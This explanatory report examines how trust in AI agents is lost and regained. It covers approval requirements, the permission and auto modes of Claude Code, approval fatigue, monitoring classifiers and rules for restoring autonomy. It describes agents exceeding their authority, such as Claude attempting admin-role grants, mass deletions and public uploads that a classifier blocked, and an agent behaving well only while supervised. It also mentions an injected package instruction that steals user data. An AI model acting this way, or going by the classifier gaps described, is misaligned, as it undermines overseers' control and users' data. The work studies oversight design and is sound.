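| Experiment | Chose the algorithm when they could not adjust it | Chose it when they could |
|---|---|---|
| Dietvorst and colleagues, laboratory | 32% | 73% to 76% |
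| Dietvorst and colleagues, online | 47% | 68% to 71% |
| Bohlen and colleagues | 51% | 74% |
| Sele and Chugunova | 66% | 73% |

In Dietvorst and colleagues' first two studies, people's confidence in the model did not differ notably between the groups. Reliance rose sharply without a matching rise in confidence. A team that has to keep working with an agent it does not trust needs to be able to rely on it in this way.

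A third study suggests that confidence may follow later. After a first round of forecasts, people who had been able to adjust the model were more confident in it, relative to themselves, than people who had only watched it work. They were also more likely to let it forecast alone in the second round (30% versus 12%). But the people who only watched had made no forecasts, so they had not seen how large their own errors were.

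People who could adjust the model's forecasts by only 2 percentiles were almost as willing to use it as people who could adjust them by 10, even though a change of 2 can do very little about an average error of 17.5. People may therefore accept an agent because they have a little control over it, even if that control prevents hardly any harm. Accepting the model helped participants in these studies because it forecast better than most of them did. With a worse agent, the same feeling of control would lead people to rely on it too much.

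Reviewers may miss an agent's worst mistakes even when they can change its output however they like. Sele and Chugunova found that people were less likely to adjust predictions with large errors than those with small ones, and that their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. A company should therefore not treat its reviewers' willingness to work with an agent as evidence that they are catching its errors.

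None of these models had broken a promise or exceeded its authority. The participants were reluctant to use an imperfect tool, but the rescuer has been let down by a teammate and may want much more than a token adjustment.

### The evidence trap

An agent that is not allowed to act cannot show that it has improved. In the hospital experiment, low trust never rose while participants steered the robot themselves. Trust can stay low for the same reason even at a company that relies on careful records rather than feelings about its agent.

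Suppose the company has checked ten changes by its database agent, and eight were right. Its estimate of the agent's reliability is 8/10, or 0.80, and full autonomy needs 0.92 to be worth more than manual work. If the next n changes are all correct, the estimate reaches 0.92 when

(8 + n) / (10 + n) ≥ 0.92,

which gives n ≥ 15. Under approval, the agent can earn this record, because reviewers judge every proposal. Fifteen correct proposals in a row bring it to 23 out of 25. Under manual work, it makes no proposals, so the estimate stays at 0.80 indefinitely, even if engineers fixed the fault on the first day.

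Fifteen proposals are enough only if the agent gets them all right. Each new mistake adds between 11 and 12 correct proposals to the number required. An agent that is now right 97% of the time has a 63% chance of getting the next fifteen right, and will need about 25 proposals on average to reach 0.92. An agent that is right 93% of the time also deserves to pass, but will need about 120 on average.

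Passing is also weaker evidence than it looks. A record of 23 out of 25 is compatible with a true reliability from about 0.74 to 0.99. Requiring approval remains the better arrangement until reliability reaches about 0.96, a level the agent would reach only after 46 correct proposals in a row.

If engineers found and removed the fault that caused the two old mistakes, the first ten changes no longer show how reliable the agent is, and the company can start a new record. Ruling out a reliability below 0.92 at the usual 5% level would then take 36 correct proposals in a row. If nobody knows why the mistakes happened, the company has no good reason to leave them out of the record.

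A company can test whether an agent should regain autonomy without giving it any power. Employees can do the work by hand while the agent drafts its own version of the changes, hidden from them, and someone can compare the two afterwards. A rescue robot could similarly log the orders it would have given. This works less well for physical skills, because a robot's plan to lift a beam does not show whether it would have dropped it.

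### Good conduct under supervision

A good record while an agent needs approval to act helps only if it predicts what the agent will do without approval. It often does for competence. Fifteen correct proposals in a row are about 18 times as likely from an agent that is right 97% of the time as from one that is right 80% of the time, so they are good evidence of improvement.

However, while the agent's proposals need approval, it works from a fairly clean database because reviewers remove most mistakes before it makes its next proposal. Working alone, it would build on its own errors.

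The record also depends on the reviewers. An agent that is still right only 80% of the time has a 3.5% chance of proposing fifteen correct changes in a row. But if tired reviewers notice only five in nine of its mistakes, it has about a 17% chance of appearing to do so.

After a violation of integrity, a robot's good conduct under supervision may be no evidence that it can be trusted. Suppose the rescuer doesn't know whether the robot now respects the limits of its authority or respects them only while somebody can stop it. The robot would behave well under supervision in either case, so its good conduct doesn't help the rescuer tell which is true.

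If policy software discards every unauthorized order from the first robot, the second robot will never receive one. This shows that the software works, but not whether the first robot has changed. The log of discarded orders is more informative, because a robot that keeps trying has clearly not changed. An empty log is encouraging but not conclusive, since the robot's planner may have stopped producing unauthorized orders only because they had no effect.

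The company can get more relevant evidence by dropping the approval requirement for a small random share of changes that are easy to reverse. For example, one in ten corrections to phone numbers could take effect immediately, and an employee could check them the next day. The agent should not be able to tell which corrections skip approval. If its success rate is the same with and without approval, the company has some reason to expect good conduct after removing approval altogether. But this evidence covers only phone numbers, and an agent might behave differently when more is at stake.

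### Rules for giving autonomy back

In the database example, restoring full autonomy to an agent that is still right only 80% of the time costs 13.6 per change, while keeping approval for one that has improved to 97% costs only about 0.5. If these are the only two possibilities, the company should restore full autonomy only when it is at least 96% sure that the agent has improved. Autonomy should therefore usually rise more slowly than it fell. The case for waiting is weaker when the person who took over is doing the work badly, because each day of delay then does harm too.

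Weber and Taneja (2026), in *The Digital Apprentice*, build this asymmetry into a set of rules for AI agents that learn from a professional. For each skill separately, the agent is at one of four stages:

1. It only observes.
2. It writes drafts in isolation, and a person reviews all of them.
3. It makes proposals that take effect once a person approves them.
4. It acts alone under continuous monitoring.

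An agent can move from writing drafts to making proposals, or from making proposals to acting alone, only if people rarely have to correct its work and the correction rate is lower than it was three review periods earlier. If the system has a reliable way to score quality, enough of the agent's work must also score well. A person must then authorize the promotion. The software demotes the agent without authorization as soon as the correction rate rises too far or the agent encounters work too unlike what it has seen before. To be promoted again, the agent must meet all the conditions again and get a new authorization.

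Requiring a human to decide on each return of autonomy guards against what happened on flight 447, where the guidance bars reappeared on their own with misleading advice. Weber and Taneja also note that a low correction rate may mean the reviewer has stopped looking, so they recommend occasionally planting known errors to check.

One of the conditions requires an agent's correction rate to be lower than it was three periods ago. If a company applies this literally, an agent that never needs correction would never be promoted, because its rate cannot fall below zero. It would be enough to require that the rate is low and has not risen.

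The rules are untested. Weber and Taneja ran a small trial, with 40 to 60 prompts in each condition, in which one language model scored another's answers. This measured the quality of the answers, not whether the agent moved between stages at the right times. The trial does illustrate why a record should count only for the work it covers. When the requests moved to a new topic, the answers kept their style and their grounding in approved sources, but scored only 0.77 out of 1 for giving a clear next step.

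A company also needs to avoid repeatedly reducing and restoring an agent's autonomy because of chance. Suppose it reviews the database agent's work in batches of 25. With a single threshold of 92% correct, it reduces autonomy after a batch with three or more mistakes and restores it after a batch with two or fewer. With separate thresholds, it still reduces autonomy after three or more mistakes but restores it only after a batch with none.

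| The agent's true reliability | Chance that a batch leads to a reduction | Chance of return with a single threshold | Chance of return with separate thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 90% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 0.92 | 32% | 68% | 12% |
| 0.97 | 4% | 96% | 47% |

With a single threshold, an agent with a true reliability of 0.92 would change level after nearly every second batch, even though its reliability stayed the same. With separate thresholds, it would change level about once in six batches and spend most of its time under approval, which is the right level for it. An agent that is right 97% of the time would wait about two batches for autonomy and then keep it for about 26. The stricter rule helps most with an agent that has not improved, which would regain autonomy after one batch in ten under a single threshold but only about one in 260 under separate ones.

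The grocery robot could have used a similar rule. If it had needed a higher level of trust to resume trying hard objects than the level at which it started asking for help, it would have waited for stronger signs of trust before trying those objects again.

Restoring autonomy skill by skill lets an agent return to useful work early and limits the damage if the company has misjudged the agent. The database agent, for example, might regain the right to correct phone numbers within a week while deletions still need approval.

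This approach works less well for violations of integrity. A robot may search rooms well even if it misjudges stairs, but if it ignores the limits of its authority over orders, it may ignore other limits too. After such a violation, the team may need to reduce the robot's autonomy in several skills at once, then restore it in each skill only on evidence about that skill.

### When a reduction should be permanent

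For some actions, an agent could never build up enough evidence. Suppose the company would let its agent delete customer records without approval only if fewer than one deletion in a thousand were wrong. To show this with 95% confidence, the agent would have to make about 3,000 correct deletions in a row. At ten a week, that would take nearly six years, and the company would probably have replaced the agent by then. Approving ten deletions a week takes very little time, so the company can reasonably decide never to lift the approval requirement.

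A reduction should also stay in place if the agent's priorities caused a violation and nobody can change them or verify that they have changed. More supervised work will not show whether they have changed, for the reasons given above. People also keep the moral decisions they have reserved for themselves, whatever the agent's record.

"Permanent" here should mean for as long as the agent and the task stay the same. If engineers replace the software that chose to give the order, the rescue team has a new agent to assess. The new agent should not inherit the old one's restrictions or any autonomy the old one had earned. Even a routine update can make an agent's earlier record out of date.

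People may find a lasting restriction easier to live with than managers expect. In the third forecasting study by Dietvorst and colleagues, 53% of the people who could change forecasts by at most 10 percentiles chose the same arrangement again after learning how far off their first forecasts had been. People who could change the forecasts freely were no more satisfied. But the study consisted of two short rounds on one day, and an employee who has to approve deletions for years may feel differently.

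## Autonomy settings in language-model agents

Users of a language-model agent can often change its autonomy with a single keystroke. A coding agent, for example, reads and edits files and runs commands on the user's computer, and its settings determine which of these actions need the user's permission. Some developers publish figures on how people use these settings, so there is evidence about approval from everyday work as well as from experiments.

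### Permission modes

Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, has six permission modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists what the agent can do in each one without asking.

| Mode | What the agent can do without asking | What happens to other actions |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Read files | The user has to approve most of them |
| Accept edits | Read files, and edit, move or delete them inside the project folder | The user has to approve most of them |
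| Plan | Read files, explore and write a plan | Edits have to wait until the user approves the plan |
| Auto | Most things, though a second language model (the classifier) checks the riskier actions first | The classifier blocks them |
| Don't ask | Run read-only commands and anything on a list the user wrote in advance | The software refuses them |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything | A few still need approval |

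Users can add rules for particular actions on top of these modes. A deny rule blocks an action in every mode, even the one that bypasses permissions. As with KAoS policies, software outside the language model enforces the modes and rules, so asking Claude in the conversation to change the mode has no effect.

A limit that a user states only in conversation is weaker than a deny rule. If the user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent should not upload code to the shared repository, the classifier in auto mode treats this as a reason to block uploads. But the classifier finds the limit by rereading the conversation before each decision, so the limit can disappear when the software shortens a long conversation. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anyone who needs a guarantee. A user who has stopped trusting an agent should therefore change its settings as well as tell it what not to do.

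OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works freely inside a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer, and asks for permission only when an action would cross the sandbox's boundary, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a scientific computing system with three settings. At "assist", the agent only proposes changes and the user makes them. At "approve", the agent makes changes but needs permission for the riskier ones. At "autopilot", it needs no permission.

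### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels of agent autonomy by the user's role. A user acting as an operator makes the plans and decisions, and the agent helps on request. A collaborator shares planning and work with the agent and can take over the agent's part at any time. A consultant gives advice and feedback while the agent leads, and may have no way to take over directly. An approver mainly decides whether particular actions may go ahead, and an observer mostly watches.

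The permission settings match these roles only roughly:

| Role | Closest setting |
|---|---|
| Operator | PegasusAI Studio's "assist" |
| Collaborator | Claude Code's manual or accept-edits mode, with the user working on the same files |
| Consultant | Plan mode |
| Approver | Auto mode, with rules that require approval for a few important actions |
| Observer | Bypass permissions |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang count an agent that has to consult its user before every action as having low autonomy, however capable it is. Manual mode, in which the user approves one action after another, therefore gives the agent less autonomy than their approver level. That level is the second most autonomous of five, and the user should hear from the agent only occasionally.

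Plan mode also mixes the roles of collaborator and consultant. Claude Code users can edit the plan directly, as a collaborator would, whereas a consultant would ask the agent to revise it. When they accept the plan, they choose whether the agent continues in auto mode or asks about each edit. Choosing auto mode can therefore take a user from helping to write the plan to hardly being involved.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang also separate autonomy from agency, which depends on the tools an agent has. An agent that can use only a calculator has little agency, but it can run all day without supervision. Someone who has lost trust in an agent can take away some of its tools, require more human involvement in how it uses them, or do both.

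### How people use automatic approval

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Interruptions became more frequent too. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced people did so in about 9%. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

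Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Someone who approves each action in advance rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong.

The agent also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. It did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. To find out why, the researchers had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions and 500,000 completed turns by cause.

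| Why the agent stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To correct it or supply missing technical context | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | It was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To ask for passwords or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
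| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change what they wanted | 5% |

Only about one stop in nine was a request for approval, so most of these stops don't show the agent giving up authority it could have used. The researchers also warn that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

These figures measure reliance and are weak evidence about trust. Claude Code required approval by default when Anthropic collected the data, so part of the increase in automatic approval may come from people discovering the setting. People who lose trust in the agent may also stop using it long before their 750th session, which could make automatic approval more common among experienced users even if nobody's trust had risen. Following the same people over time and asking them how much they trust the agent would help separate these explanations.

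An interruption does not always mean that a person has lost trust in the agent. Nearly one in five interruptions came from people who had enough help, wanted to do the next step themselves, or had changed their minds.

Newer data may be even harder to interpret. In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, so a person can now rely on automatic approval without having chosen it. Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working rather than stop to ask clarifying questions, so it may ask them less often than it did in the February study.

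### Approval fatigue

People who receive too many permission prompts may start approving them without reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the actions are probably harmless and right to approve, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Testing whether users read the prompts requires including one that they should refuse.

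Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the time early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

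In this experiment, having a human approve every action added almost nothing to the automatic check. The testers caught only six commands that the classifier missed, so requiring both checks would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937, raising the share stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so people protecting their own files might do better. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, finds it convincing that constant confirmation doesn't keep people safe. But he points out that auto mode missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent evidence about attacks.

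Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because Anthropic did not assign people to a mode at random, and people may have used manual approval for riskier work.

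In the database example, if reviewers caught only 13.6% of wrong changes, the trust requirement would rise to about 0.94, above the 0.92 required for full autonomy. An automatic check that caught 89% of them, took no one's time and never blocked a correct change would lower the requirement to about 0.60. A real check will block some correct changes, and subtle errors in a database may be harder to catch than dangerous commands.

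According to Anthropic, users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Plans are larger decisions and come up less often, so people may read them more carefully. They may also reject plans more often because a plan contains more to disagree with.

When people approve everything, the agent has more autonomy in practice than its settings suggest. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore recommends measuring how long reviewers take and how often they edit or reject proposals. Like Weber and Taneja, it also recommends testing reviewers with planted errors, which the company blocks before they take effect. A company should do both before it relies on approval to control an agent it distrusts.

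### Falling back from automatic to manual approval

Claude Code's auto mode has a small built-in form of graceful degradation. When the agent repeatedly tries things that the classifier considers unsafe, the software goes back to asking the user. Suppose a user asks the agent to clear old test data out of a company's cloud storage:

1. The agent tries to delete a large number of files at once, and the classifier blocks the command.
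2. The agent learns of the block, usually without a detailed reason, and tries another way. The user sees a notice and can approve the blocked command by hand.
3. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in total during the session, auto mode pauses and the software starts asking the user for approval.
4. If the user approves the action in the prompt, auto mode resumes.

Users cannot change these thresholds. Any allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks, but the total resets only after it reaches 20 and triggers a pause.

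The limit of three consecutive blocks mostly detects an agent that is stuck, and the limit of 20 total blocks detects problems that build up slowly. Cursor, which makes another coding agent, reports that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. If Claude Code's classifier blocked actions at random at that rate, it would take about 16,000 checks on average to block three in a row, but only about 500 to reach 20 blocks. If the agent were stuck on a forbidden task and the classifier blocked half its actions, three in a row would take only about 14 checks.

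According to Anthropic, repeated blocks usually mean that the classifier lacks information about the user's systems. The agent may have done nothing wrong, in which case restoring its autonomy after one approval makes sense. This fallback is not designed for lost trust. If users approve these prompts as readily as others, the pause will nearly always end at the first prompt. The decision also passes from the classifier to a person who, if the testers are typical, is much worse at spotting danger. People may pay more attention to a prompt after a long period without any, but Anthropic doesn't report testing this.

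Zagarella proposes a more cautious rule in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body. Like Weber and Taneja's rules, it tightens checks immediately after a failure and relaxes them only after sustained success.

A Claude Code user who has lost trust in the agent can switch to manual mode. In that mode, prompts for many commands include an option to approve the command and return to auto mode, so a user tired of answering prompts could restore the agent's autonomy with one click. An organization that wants the reduction to last can disable auto mode for all its users.

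If nobody is available to answer, as when the agent runs in an automated process, the software refuses the blocked action and the agent continues working. This prevents the dangerous action, but the agent may keep trying other versions of it for hours.

### Learning what a person will accept

Fixed rules treat all users alike, although one person may be happy to let an agent install software that another would want to check first. *Progressive Autonomy as Preference Learning* (Ou, 2026) is a formal proposal for a gateway between the agent and its tools that learns each person's risk tolerance from what they approve and deny.

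The gateway assumes that every action *x*, in its context, has a hidden score *f(x)* for how acceptable the person finds it. The probability of approval is Φ(*f(x)*), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. A score of 0 gives a 50% chance of approval, and a score of 1.5 gives about 93%. The gateway cannot observe the score, so it proceeds as follows:

1. It records which tool the agent wants to use, on what, and for which task.
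2. It compares the action with earlier ones, giving more weight to decisions that are similar and recent.
3. From these it estimates the score's average value, μ, and its uncertainty, σ, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process.
4. It calculates the probability of approval, which is approximately Φ(μ / √(1 + σ²)).
5. It allows the action if this probability is above an upper threshold, blocks it if it is below a lower one, and otherwise asks the person.
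6. It adds the person's answer to its evidence.

Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 and 0.10, and the agent wants to write a file to a test folder. If the gateway estimates a score of 1.5 with an uncertainty of 0.5, the probability of approval is about 0.91, so the agent may go ahead. If the score is the same but the uncertainty is 2, the probability falls to about 0.75 and the gateway requests approval. A new tool has no history, so its use also requires approval.

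Ou tested the gateway only in simulation. A computer-generated supervisor judged 1,500 actions involving 18 tools, and Ou repeated the simulation six times with different random numbers. At the 750th action, the supervisor's accumulated trust abruptly reset. In the phase that included this change, the gateway decided 68% of actions by itself and was right 97.3% of the time. Over the last 940 actions, it asked 508 questions, which Ou describes as a 1.8-fold reduction compared with asking every time. (The shares of actions that Ou reports the gateway asking about, 32% and 36% in the two phases, would imply only about 315 questions, so the size of the saving is unclear.)

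With the same number of questions, the gateway learned the supervisor's limits slightly less accurately when it asked about cases where its predictions were uncertain (76.5%) than when it asked at random (78.4%). Asking based on uncertainty also means that the gateway stops asking about an action once it predicts approval with high confidence. If the person later loses trust in the agent, the gateway may keep allowing that action because it never collects the evidence that would change its estimate. It could occasionally ask about actions it predicts the person will approve, but a user who has lost trust also needs a direct way to reset what it has learned.

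The simulated supervisor's answers also reflected its tolerance for risk, apart from some random variation. If a real person approved 97% of prompts out of habit, the gateway would learn to treat fatigue as tolerance for risk. It would then send fewer and fewer prompts, and the person would have fewer chances to correct it.

The gateway's guesses about similar actions mean fewer questions for the person, but they may also allow something the person never agreed to. In Ou's simulation, the gateway guessed correctly 98.7% of the time whether the agent could write to a folder it had never asked about. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) instead requires that software never silently allow an action outside the current policy, though the policy can grow as the user gives feedback. This is safer for an agent that has already exceeded its authority, but the person has to answer more questions.

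### Detecting drift and giving up control

Ou's gateway learns about the person, whereas *Intelligence as Managed Autonomy* proposes that the agent monitor its own reliability. The paper is about epistemic drift, in which an agent keeps operating as its reasoning gradually loses its basis in evidence. Its model, SMARt, has four states: Stable, Meta-cognitive (the agent examines its own reasoning), Assisted and Regulated.

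The database agent might go through them in this way:

1. In the Stable state, it corrects records as usual until a check finds that several recent changes contradict the customers' files.
2. It suspends its work and enters the Meta-cognitive state, where it reviews its assumptions and tries to recover.
3. If it hasn't recovered within a set time, it enters the Assisted state and asks an employee for help.
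4. If its work is still unreliable, it enters the Regulated state and surrenders control, and people decide what it may do next.

The paper describes the transitions with a timed, guarded Petri net, a mathematical diagram in which a system moves between states only when certain conditions hold and within certain times. The net can be used to prove, for example, that under specified conditions the agent must escalate and people can always regain control. The proofs assume that the triggers are complete and sound, which roughly means that they detect every relevant failure and don't go off when there is none. That is a demanding assumption for a language model, which may not detect its own mistake, as when the office agent brought the wrong label. If no trigger detects the drift, the agent stays in the Stable state and keeps working.

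The paper supports the model with formal analysis. In *Managed Autonomy at Runtime*, Ramaswamy and Wang (2026) built a control system based on the model and tested it in 10,000 simulated episodes with three robot arms on an assembly task. They based the size of the faults on measurements of how real robot arms lose accuracy. Their system detected 99.6% of anomalies, compared with 2.1% for a single-agent baseline, which is easy to beat. The result provides little evidence about drift in a language model, because an arm that drifts out of position is much easier to measure than an agent that has misunderstood its task.

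The recovery step also needs a rule for when to hand the problem to a human. *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery* (2026) gives one for language-model agents. The system finds the first step that departed from the task and checks what the agent has changed since then. If any change is irreversible or unrelated to the task, the system escalates to a human. Otherwise, it returns the agent to the step before the drift began. It writes a short report in both cases.

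### Narrower permissions and reversible actions

People are poor at checking a long series of requests, so it is often better to limit what can go wrong. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement in which the software first blocks any action on a forbidden list, then allows any on a low-risk list, and asks a person about the rest. It sorts actions by whether anyone can undo them and how much damage they could do. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* gives similar advice and also recommends that companies arrange a backup for when the usual reviewer is unavailable.

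Requiring approval only for irreversible actions could greatly reduce the number of requests. In nearly a million actions by agents using its models, Anthropic found that only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an employee who now approves 500 actions a day would have about four to consider and could take several minutes over each. Claude estimated the 0.8%, though. A reversible mistake also does lasting harm if nobody notices it in time to undo it.

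Narrow permissions can also stop harm that no reviewer would recognize. Willison gives the example of a software package whose instructions tell an agent to download some files before running its tests. The download command looks routine, but the program it runs steals the user's data. Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. The program then has no private data to steal, even if a reviewer approves the command.

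But users often loosen an agent's permissions. According to Anthropic, by June 2026 almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules to allow some commands in advance. Many of these rules covered any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. Users who tire of permission prompts may therefore give an agent more autonomy than they would have if it had asked less often.

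Rules that users write themselves may also work poorly. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved each action, some relied on automatic review, and some wrote policies based on the consequences of actions. The policies blocked less overreach than either other method, and people had explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Narrower permissions are therefore likely to work better when an expert writes them and tests them against realistic mistakes.

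### How organizations have adjusted permissions

Organizations that run these agents change the agents' permissions in response to experience. The cases below involve near misses, known risks and users' complaints. None began with an error that had already done damage, so they are only indirect evidence of what happens after an agent loses an organization's trust.

*PegasusAI Studio* describes two permissions that its developers tightened after using the system. Agents on the "approve" setting may edit files inside the user's project, but they now need permission to write anywhere else in the user's home folder. An agent that could write there freely might loosen its own limits by changing its configuration. The system also now requires approval each time an agent submits a scientific workflow, even if the user has turned off confirmation for routine commands. Both changes restrict particular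 actions and leave the agent free to do most of its work.

Anthropic describes three near misses from its own staff's use of Claude. In one, Claude tried to shut down about two thousand running programs and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of processors. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to assign a role with full administrative control. In the third, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. The classifier blocked all three attempts, and Claude then either found a safer way or asked the user. Anthropic doesn't report restricting Claude further afterwards, and three selected successes aren't enough to estimate how often the classifier fails.

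Anthropic has also loosened some limits and tightened others. Earlier versions of auto mode blocked the agent from uploading code directly to a project's main branch, the copy of the code that everyone shares. Later versions allowed routine uploads, and the current one allows uploads to most branches but checks their content for secrets and other sensitive data. Over the same period, Anthropic added blocks on other actions, such as disabling security tests. An agent can therefore gain autonomy for some actions while losing it for others, much as in the schemes for restoring autonomy skill by skill.

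Engineers at the payroll company Gusto were so tired of permission prompts that they were starting to bypass the checks entirely. Gusto adopted auto mode, and from mid-May 2026 its classifier blocked something in about 10% of sessions. The figure comes from Anthropic, which sells the product, and doesn't show how many blocks prevented harm. But an engineer who bypasses permissions has almost no protection, so auto mode probably gave more protection in practice to those who had stopped tolerating prompts, even though it demanded less of them.
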